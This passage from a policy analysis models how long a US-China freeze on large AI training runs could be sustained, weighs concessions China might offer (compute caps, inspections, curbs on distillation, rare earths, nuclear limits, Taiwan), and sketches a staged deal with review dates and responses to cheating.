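The last row of the table is a problem for deals that let the follower catch up. A follower with equal compute, still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. If the two states also had equally good models, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, so Gan asks how large a lead would have to be to matter. If a lead of 12 months of full-speed progress were decisive, support would end in month 12.4. If it took 18 months, support would end in month 22.8. But Plan A's pause near parity is meant to last five years. Plan A assumes slower growth in compute than this example does, but it would probably still need much cheaper monitoring.

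The result also depends heavily on the estimate of a year. Scher and colleagues expect six months, which is less than 6.89 months, so if they are right, the freeze in the example fails on the first day.

### A leader that expects to win

The main example gives each state half the control if they race, which is an odd assumption for a leader and a follower. Gan tests other shares in an appendix, and anyone can check the results from the formulas. With a 60:40 split, the follower's payoffs become:

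- both comply: 0.9 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.14
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.8 = 0.76
- it advances alone: still 3.2

Its gain from the freeze falls from 1.5 to 1.38, and its temptation rises from 0.383 to ln(2.44 / 1.38), or 0.57. It would pay for at most 0.051 findings a month, so the freeze needs a response window of at least 11.15 months. The catch-up time drops below this minimum in month 2.9.

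By the same formulas, the freeze in this example can survive only a little inequality. It fails from the start if the leader's share is above about 62 percent. Above two thirds, inspections would also fail to deter the leader from cheating, because a follower that caught it would get less from racing than from staying paused, so the follower's threat to restart would not be credible. In the earlier worked example, the leader's chance of winning was 80 percent.

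These results assume that the deal would divide control 60:40, as a race would. A freeze tends to preserve the existing balance, but the two states could agree on another division. If the deal divided control equally and a race would still divide it 60:40, then by the same formulas the leader would still gain from the freeze, and support would last until about month 17. A leader that insists on its full advantage may therefore get a deal that collapses within a few months.

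Concessions by the follower can shorten a freeze for the same reason. Consider the case of equal shares again, with a concession to the leader that reduces the follower's payoff by 0.2, or 13 percent of its gain. If the follower has to make the concession only when the freeze survives, support ends in less than four months, because it can avoid conceding by cheating. If it concedes in advance and can't reverse the concession, support lasts until about month 14 or 15, because the concession no longer affects its decision to cheat. The leader should therefore prefer a concession in advance, while the follower has the opposite interest, as Libya's experience showed.

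### What the dates depend on

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also assumed. The direction of each effect is more reliable than the month in which support ends.

The cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the risk of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. In the main example, no freeze is possible once the cost per unit exceeds 47. If exposure harmed either state three quarters as much as the cost of inspections, the agreement would fail at the start. Chinese strategists who rely on hiding their forces might consider exposure much more harmful than that.

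The model assumes that inspectors never make a false accusation and have the same chance of finding a cheater every month, but real inspectors might never find a well-hidden site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that about a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips might remain untraced, and that inspectors could not fully rule out a hidden facility of even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one would be difficult. A hidden programme of that size would also be slow. It would have under 4 percent of the chips in ChinaTalk's estimate for China, which by the square-root rule gives about a fifth of the normal research speed. In the simple formula, the follower would then need almost two years to catch up instead of one.

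The model also assumes that the follower wins once it passes the frozen leader, which need not be true in Gan's own simulation. There, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year freeze would pass the leader, but the leader would restart with far more research capacity and still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. If only that milestone matters, the follower has little reason to cheat, and a secret advance by the leader becomes the greater danger. The example assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to such an advance. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, support for the freeze can end in month 12.4.

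The risk figures are milder than those in the scenario that supplies the rest of the numbers, where a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that level, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by restarting, so its threat to restart is not believable and the agreement cannot be supported. Safety research during the freeze gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement becomes supportable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A freeze can also fail because the risk is too low. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the freeze is worth so little that support ends almost immediately.

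### Review dates, relaxation and exit

Finke recommends a first term of five years, more than three times as long as the main example supports. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap on training. If the governments could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire.

Conditions of this kind have little precedent. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specified a result that, once achieved, would end the treaty. They set a period or let members leave. The 1991 treaty on strategic weapons (START), for example, ran for 15 years, with five-year extensions and a right to withdraw on six months' notice.

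The condition for relaxing a limit should track the danger, and both governments should be able to tell when it has been met, but these aims conflict. A date is easy to check but doesn't measure safety. Progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to judge. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to break an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have relaxed their limits too soon. Companies that wanted to resume training would also work hard to pass whatever test the treaty named.

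Scher and colleagues set no end date. Their conditions for lifting the limits include a years-long record of success in making AI safe and an established consensus that the methods work. Meeting them could take decades. In that time, a cap on training alone would weaken a great deal, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years at that pace, a developer could match a run of 10^24 operations, the size their treaty bans, with about 4 × 10^21, which would not need approval. Finke's agreement, unlike theirs, does not restrict research, so its cap might have to be lowered over time to hold AI to the same level of ability.

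Review dates could also protect the leader directly. If a freeze is scheduled to end before a cheating follower could catch up, the leader will still be ahead when development resumes, even if inspectors miss the cheating. In the main example, the first term could last just under 12 months, the next about eight and a half, and the one after that about six and a half, because the catch-up time keeps falling. Before each renewal, inspectors would also have to confirm that the follower had not used the previous term to advance. Short terms protect the follower much less, because a leader that cheats extends its lead from the first day.

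Finke proposes allowing early withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. The notice period is based on how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The exit clause is meant for the case where a country outside the agreement suddenly becomes a serious competitor, and Finke would omit it if no such country existed. Four months is short compared with other treaties, but by about month 33 of the freeze in the main example, the follower would need only four months to catch up in secret, so a follower that meant to break the agreement would have no reason to give notice.

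An agreement that ends if the governments can't agree at a review favours the state that expects to do better in a new race, since that state can demand concessions for staying. That would be the United States, given its present advantage in chips. China should therefore prefer limits that continue until both sides agree to lift them, unless it expects to have overtaken American chip production by the review date.

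## What a lagging state can offer, and what each offer is worth

If a limit on AI is about to expire and the leader expects to win the race that follows, the follower has to give the leader a reason to renew the limit. China could offer restrictions on its own AI, concessions on weapons and trade, or political restraint. The best offers would matter a lot to the United States, require little sacrifice from China and be easy to check. The United States would prefer concessions that China can't take back, while China would want to be able to take them back if Washington broke its word.

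The ratings in this table are rough judgments:

| China's concession | Value to the United States | Cost to China | Ease of checking | How quickly China could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lower ceiling on compute or capability | High | High for compute, perhaps lower for capability | Hard without inspectors | Months |
| Earlier or deeper inspection | High | High | Easy | Access in a day, but not what inspectors have learned |
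| An end to smuggling, theft and distillation | Medium to high | Low during a freeze, high in a race | Partial | Weeks |
| Keeping dangerous model weights private | High against terrorism, low in a race | Low now, but rising | Easy | A day |
| A halt to its nuclear build-up | High | Very high | Easy for silos, hard for warheads | It could resume at once, but not recover lost years |
| A secure supply of rare earths | High now, lower later | Medium | Easy | A day, except for metal already delivered |
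| Restraint over Taiwan | Very high | Very high | Easy for exercises, impossible for intentions | A day |

### A lower ceiling

China could accept a lower limit than the United States, as Japan did with battleships. A cap on its total compute would mainly stop future growth. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips this year, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to a House committee in April. Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they would add 13 percent to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, so a cap would restrict China far more than its present production suggests.

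Beijing might give up less by accepting a cap on capability. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers care less about building AI that matches humans at everything than about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. For that they need many chips, but not necessarily the strongest models, which Washington fears most. A lower cap on training alone could therefore benefit the United States more than it hurt China. But DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building human-level AI, and Beijing's priorities may change once it sees what the strongest American models can do.

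China has not offered a ceiling on compute or capability, and either would conflict with the equal right to develop AI that it claims for all countries. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government has said that the guardrails include such a ceiling.

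### Inspection

Letting inspectors in early would settle how many chips China has, which ChinaTalk estimates at between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Errors in such estimates have lasting effects. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that a wrong figure could lead Washington to approve or block a year's worth of chip orders, and that chips stay in use for several years. An accurate count would spare the United States from planning for the highest estimate. But China would reveal its suppliers and weaknesses, and it could not take that information back.

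Beijing has not offered to admit inspectors, and its military writers value secrecy. It could start by allowing inspections of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's count. These inspections would not bring Americans onto Chinese soil. Washington can also learn about many of these chips from their owners, so inspecting them would reveal less than inspecting chips in China.

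Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest another model, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to find out whether their instruments could verify compliance with a treaty. An AI version could test monitoring devices at one data centre in each country. Both governments would learn whether the devices worked before they had to rely on them.

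### Smuggling, theft and distillation

Smuggled chips make up about 16 percent of China's compute, by ChinaTalk's count. Beijing could present a crackdown on smuggling as help for its own chipmakers, which Chan says had 41 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025. China's internet regulator had already told companies not to buy Nvidia chips by September 2025, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. But the developers who use smuggled chips are short of compute, and a crackdown would take some of it away before Huawei could replace it.

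The value of ending distillation is less certain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented large distillation campaigns, some run through networks of accounts that hide who is behind them. But Chan believes distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories also make real advances of their own.

In the main example of Gan's formula for catch-up time, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It would need about 16 months if it learned from the leader half as fast, and about 29 if it learned nothing from the leader. Distillation is only one way of learning from the leader, so ending it would add less than the full 17-month difference.

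An offer to give up distillation would also be some evidence that China intends to comply with a freeze. A government planning a breakout would need copied outputs, so it would lose more by giving them up than one that meant to comply, which would have little use for them. American companies can look for suspicious use on their own servers without entering China, although they can't always tell who is responsible.

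In September 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A new promise not to steal model weights would also be hard to rely on, because the victim may not notice the theft and the thief can't prove it kept no copy. There is no sign that Beijing has offered to give up distillation.

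### Model weights

The United States could easily verify compliance with a ban on releasing model weights, since any release would be public. But one breach could undo years of compliance, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

Open release has served China well. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. If China gave up open release altogether, its companies would lose many of their foreign users, who could switch to American models.

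A narrower ban would cover only models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. China would give up little at first, because in July its best model was well behind the strongest American ones at cyberattack. As Chinese models improved, China would give up more and the ban would become more valuable to Washington, so China should find this concession easiest to make now. It might also benefit from the ban, since terrorists could use the same models against Chinese targets. Beijing has not offered such a ban, and the rules it has discussed in the AI talks concern reporting incidents.

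### China's nuclear build-up

China has about 620 nuclear warheads and will probably have more than 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to Pentagon estimates cited in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (Feng, 2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February, and Trump wants a new one that includes China. He would value a halt to China's buildup even if it had nothing to do with AI.

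Beijing's public position changed a little in the autumn. On 16 October a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage (Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026)). On 19 November Xi, Trump and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not agree on any limits. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates.

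Trump also told Fox News that the Chinese say they will stop building if the United States gives up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". If China would otherwise add 380 warheads by 2030, it is asking for about five American weapons for each warhead it doesn't build. China has not confirmed the offer, so it may have been a passing remark or a way of saying no.

A lagging AI power has a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. AI might one day help the leader find the lagging state's hidden missiles or break into the systems that control them, and a larger arsenal would help protect against both. If China accepted second place in AI and also limited its nuclear forces, it would have much less protection if the United States broke the deal. Feng adds that Beijing has seen how Trump treats adversaries that don't have the bomb. A nuclear halt would therefore be a very large concession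 for China to make in exchange for an AI agreement.

### Rare earths and other goods

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which are used in high-performance magnets. It has already traded access to them for looser chip controls more than once. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November China extended the pause in its newer controls by two months. The pause covers five metals and some processing equipment and battery materials, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Exporters still need a licence for each sale of seven other rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in magnets for missiles and electric cars.

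China has separately suspended its curbs on gallium, germanium and other materials until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). These short extensions make Chinese supply a weak concession, because American factories can't plan around a promise that may lapse in eight weeks. Delivering enough metal for an American reserve would be a stronger concession, because China could not take the metal back. Each delivery would also weaken China's threat to cut off supplies. That threat will probably weaken anyway as other countries open mines and refineries, so China has a reason to bargain with it soon.

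*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that China also leads in other industries, including batteries and electrical transformers. In June 2025 the newsletter Interconnected suggested that Chinese companies could license battery technology to American carmakers, as CATL had already done with Ford. The benefits of licensing would last longer than a promise of supply, because know-how is hard to take back. China should be more careful about selling transformers and other power equipment, because American data centres need them and the sales could help the United States pull further ahead.

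China can also promise to buy soybeans and aircraft, as it did in its 2020 trade agreement with Trump. A contributor to the ChinaFile discussion judged that the agreement had not rebalanced trade. Such purchases appeal to a president who wants quick results, but they don't make AI safer or a freeze easier to enforce.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, so the United States would gain a great deal if China ruled out an attack or a blockade. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of the worst conflict it modelled at $10.6 trillion in the first year, almost a tenth of the world's output. But Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and has never ruled out force. Xi would find a formal promise not to use force harder to defend at home than almost any limit on AI.

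The current bargaining is over what the United States might concede. In May, Trump said he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). Xi had just warned him of "clashes and even conflicts" over the island. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) reports that in September Beijing was believed to have threatened to cancel Xi's visit to Washington if Trump approved the package. As of November, Trump had still not approved it.

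Washington and Beijing tried to strike a bargain over Taiwan in 1982. The United States said it would gradually reduce its arms sales to the island, but President Reagan wrote in an accompanying memo that the reduction depended absolutely on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. He also assured Taiwan that he would not set a date for ending the sales. Washington and Beijing never agreed on how fast the sales should fall or what would count as a threat to peace, and they are still arguing 44 years later.

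An AI deal that included Taiwan would face the same dispute. The United States would also be trading away the security of people who had no part in the negotiations. Smaller steps, such as fewer Chinese exercises near the island, would be visible and easier to match, but China could reverse them in a day. Leaving Taiwan out would not fully protect a deal, because China could still suspend AI inspections over U.S. arms sales to Taiwan, as it did with nuclear talks in 2024.

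### What China would ask for in return

China could ask for finished chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the American rule of January 2026 could allow sales of up to two million H200s. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so two million would add about 70 percent to the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by April, although Bessent has described a "paucity of orders". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that the November summit left open.

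Chipmaking machines would probably be worth more to Beijing. According to Interconnected in 2025, China would want looser controls on these machines more than anything else, and the United States would be least willing to sell them. Chan's testimony supports the first point. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and this is still the main obstacle to making more AI chips. Washington could not easily recover a machine after delivery, although it could withhold spare parts.

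Access to American models would be easier for Washington to grant, since developers can run the models on their own servers and cut off a customer at any time. Access would partly make up for a lower ceiling on Chinese models. It would also give Chinese companies more opportunities to distill American models, so the two countries would have to agree on access and distillation together.

China could also ask for a share of the economic gains. BigGo Finance reports that the November talks covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, and Interconnected has suggested letting Chinese carmakers build cars in the United States through joint ventures. These benefits would help Beijing defend a deal at home, but the United States could withdraw tariff cuts as quickly as it granted them.

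Washington would give up even less by making security promises. Brundage and Werner want the United States to assure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to destabilise the Communist Party's rule. They fear that if the party saw American AI as a threat to its survival, it might neglect safety or invade Taiwan sooner. After Ukraine's experience with security assurances, China would probably give little weight to a general one. A promise not to use AI against China's nuclear command systems would be more specific and would protect both countries from an accidental war, but inspectors could not check it without seeing some of the most secret American military programmes.

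### What the earlier bargains suggest

Lagging states have accepted unequal limits when they expected to do worse without them, as Japan did in 1922. They refused in 1946 and 1967, when they expected to catch up. In the offers that succeeded, the leader often gave up little, because Congress was unlikely to fund the Pacific bases or the missile defences that the United States conceded.

Exchanges lasted longest when they involved things that the recipient could keep or the other side could not easily rebuild. Ukraine used the reactor fuel it received, and the missiles destroyed under the 1987 INF Treaty were still gone after the United States left the treaty in 2019. Promises about future conduct, such as those to respect Ukraine's borders and to lift sanctions on Iran, were less reliable.

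Past deals often included concessions outside the field being limited, but these usually went to the weaker state. Ukraine got fuel and debt relief, while Libya and Iran got trade. Japan is the only clear case of a weaker state that gave up something outside the field to win a limit on the leader. It returned Shandong to China and ended its alliance with Britain, though it might have lost the alliance anyway. China would therefore have little precedent for offering minerals or concessions over Taiwan in exchange for American restraint.

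AI differs from these cases in ways that make a bargain harder:

- **Visibility:** Outsiders could count battleships and missile silos, but they can't see what is training inside a data centre.
- **Speed:** The Washington treaty required two years' notice before a country left. If AI capabilities double every four months, they would double six times in that period.
- **Private ownership:** Navies owned the ships they scrapped in 1922, but companies own most AI. Chan says that four American companies alone planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on their own initiative.

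Because private companies are developing AI, each side would need larger concessions to accept a deal. Hughes offered to stop a programme that Congress no longer wanted to fund, whereas an American president would have to stop one that investors are paying for. None of the trade concessions now under discussion would compensate the companies for a long halt. Beijing would have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since Chinese companies would bear most of the cost of a ban on distillation or open weights.

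### A package in stages

A staged package could give each side something it keeps while limiting what it loses if the other walks away. In this example, both countries stop large training runs at the start of month 4, a date chosen for illustration.

| Stage | China | United States | China's exposure | American exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | Declares its rented chips abroad and orders companies to stop smuggling and distillation | Licenses the declared chips | Washington knows where the rented chips are and can cut them off | China has had three more months of rented computing |
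| Months 4–9 | Stops large training runs, admits inspectors to its largest data centres and ships an extra month's supply of rare earths each month | Stops large training runs, admits inspectors to its largest data centres and ships 25,000 H200s each month | Inspectors know its main sites, and its threat to cut off rare earths is weaker | Inspectors know its main sites, and China keeps up to 150,000 chips |
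| Months 10–14 | Declares all its chips, stops adding more and keeps dangerous weights private | Declares all its chips, stops adding more and gives Chinese users access to existing models | Washington has a full list of its chips | American companies lose sales, and China may copy model outputs |
| From month 15 | Renews, changes or leaves the deal | Renews, changes or leaves the deal | The United States may demand more | China may demand more |

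The first stage starts with chips in third countries because the United States could find many of them anyway. China would get relief from the November rule on foreign data centres and could present this at home as an early gain. The two countries would also use these months to test monitoring equipment at one site each.

In the second stage, neither side would risk more than a month's goods. The 150,000 chips would increase China's compute by about 5 percent. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, this would make Chinese research less than 3 percent faster. In return, the United States would build up a six-month reserve of rare earths.

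The full declaration comes third, after the United States would have stopped large training runs for six months, because China could not take it back. China could also hand over the list in encrypted form and unlock only the entries for sites that inspectors chose to visit. It could not change the list afterwards, and Washington would not see all of it.

Nuclear forces and Taiwan are not part of the package. China needs some protection if the deal fails, and disputes over either could hold up everything else.

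### If the United States took the gains and left

If the United States left the deal at the end of month 9, it would keep the rare earths, China would keep the chips, and each would keep what its inspectors had learned. Both countries would have lost the same six months of large training runs, so the gap between their models would be about the same. Chinese companies would have gone nine months without distillation, but China could go back to smuggling and distillation within weeks.

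China would mainly lose leverage. A six-month reserve would let American factories keep running for that long after China cut off supplies, and Washington could use the time to tighten its chip controls. China could reduce this danger by limiting the reserve to two or three months, but the concession would then be worth less to the United States.

The stages reduce the commitment problem but don't remove it. Washington would be more tempted to leave after the third stage, when it would know much more about China's chips and could use that knowledge to find smugglers or choose targets. Encryption would only partly solve this, because inspectors would still see every site they visited.

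The review in month 15 is another danger, because a state that expects to win a new race can demand more for staying in the deal. ChinaFile quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that what China got in a 2025 trade deal was "the promise of things that won't happen". If the United States offered only to put off the next race, China would have to make new concessions for the same promise at every review. China should therefore ask for some chips or machines to be delivered as part of the deal, because Washington can't demand further concessions for hardware it has already handed over.

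### If China cheated

In Gan's model, a hidden facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need almost two years to catch up, and even a Chinese programme using all the country's chips would need 12 months. The freeze would have its first review after 11 months, before either could catch up. The United States would renew it only after inspectors confirmed that China had not advanced. Because both countries stop adding chips six months into the freeze, the catch-up time would stay at about ten months instead of continuing to fall, so later terms could last a little under ten months.

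These terms are too long if Scher and colleagues are right that China could catch up in six months. The first review would have to come within six months after the freeze starts, before China had declared all its chips. Better algorithms could also shorten the catch-up time without new hardware. Ending distillation would help, but only if American companies could detect most attempts.

American cheating would be harder for China to guard against. Short terms offer little protection against a company that keeps training a model in secret, so China would need inspectors in American data centres as soon as the freeze began. Washington would have to persuade private companies to admit them. If the companies refused, the other concessions would matter little, because China would be giving things up for a halt it could not check.
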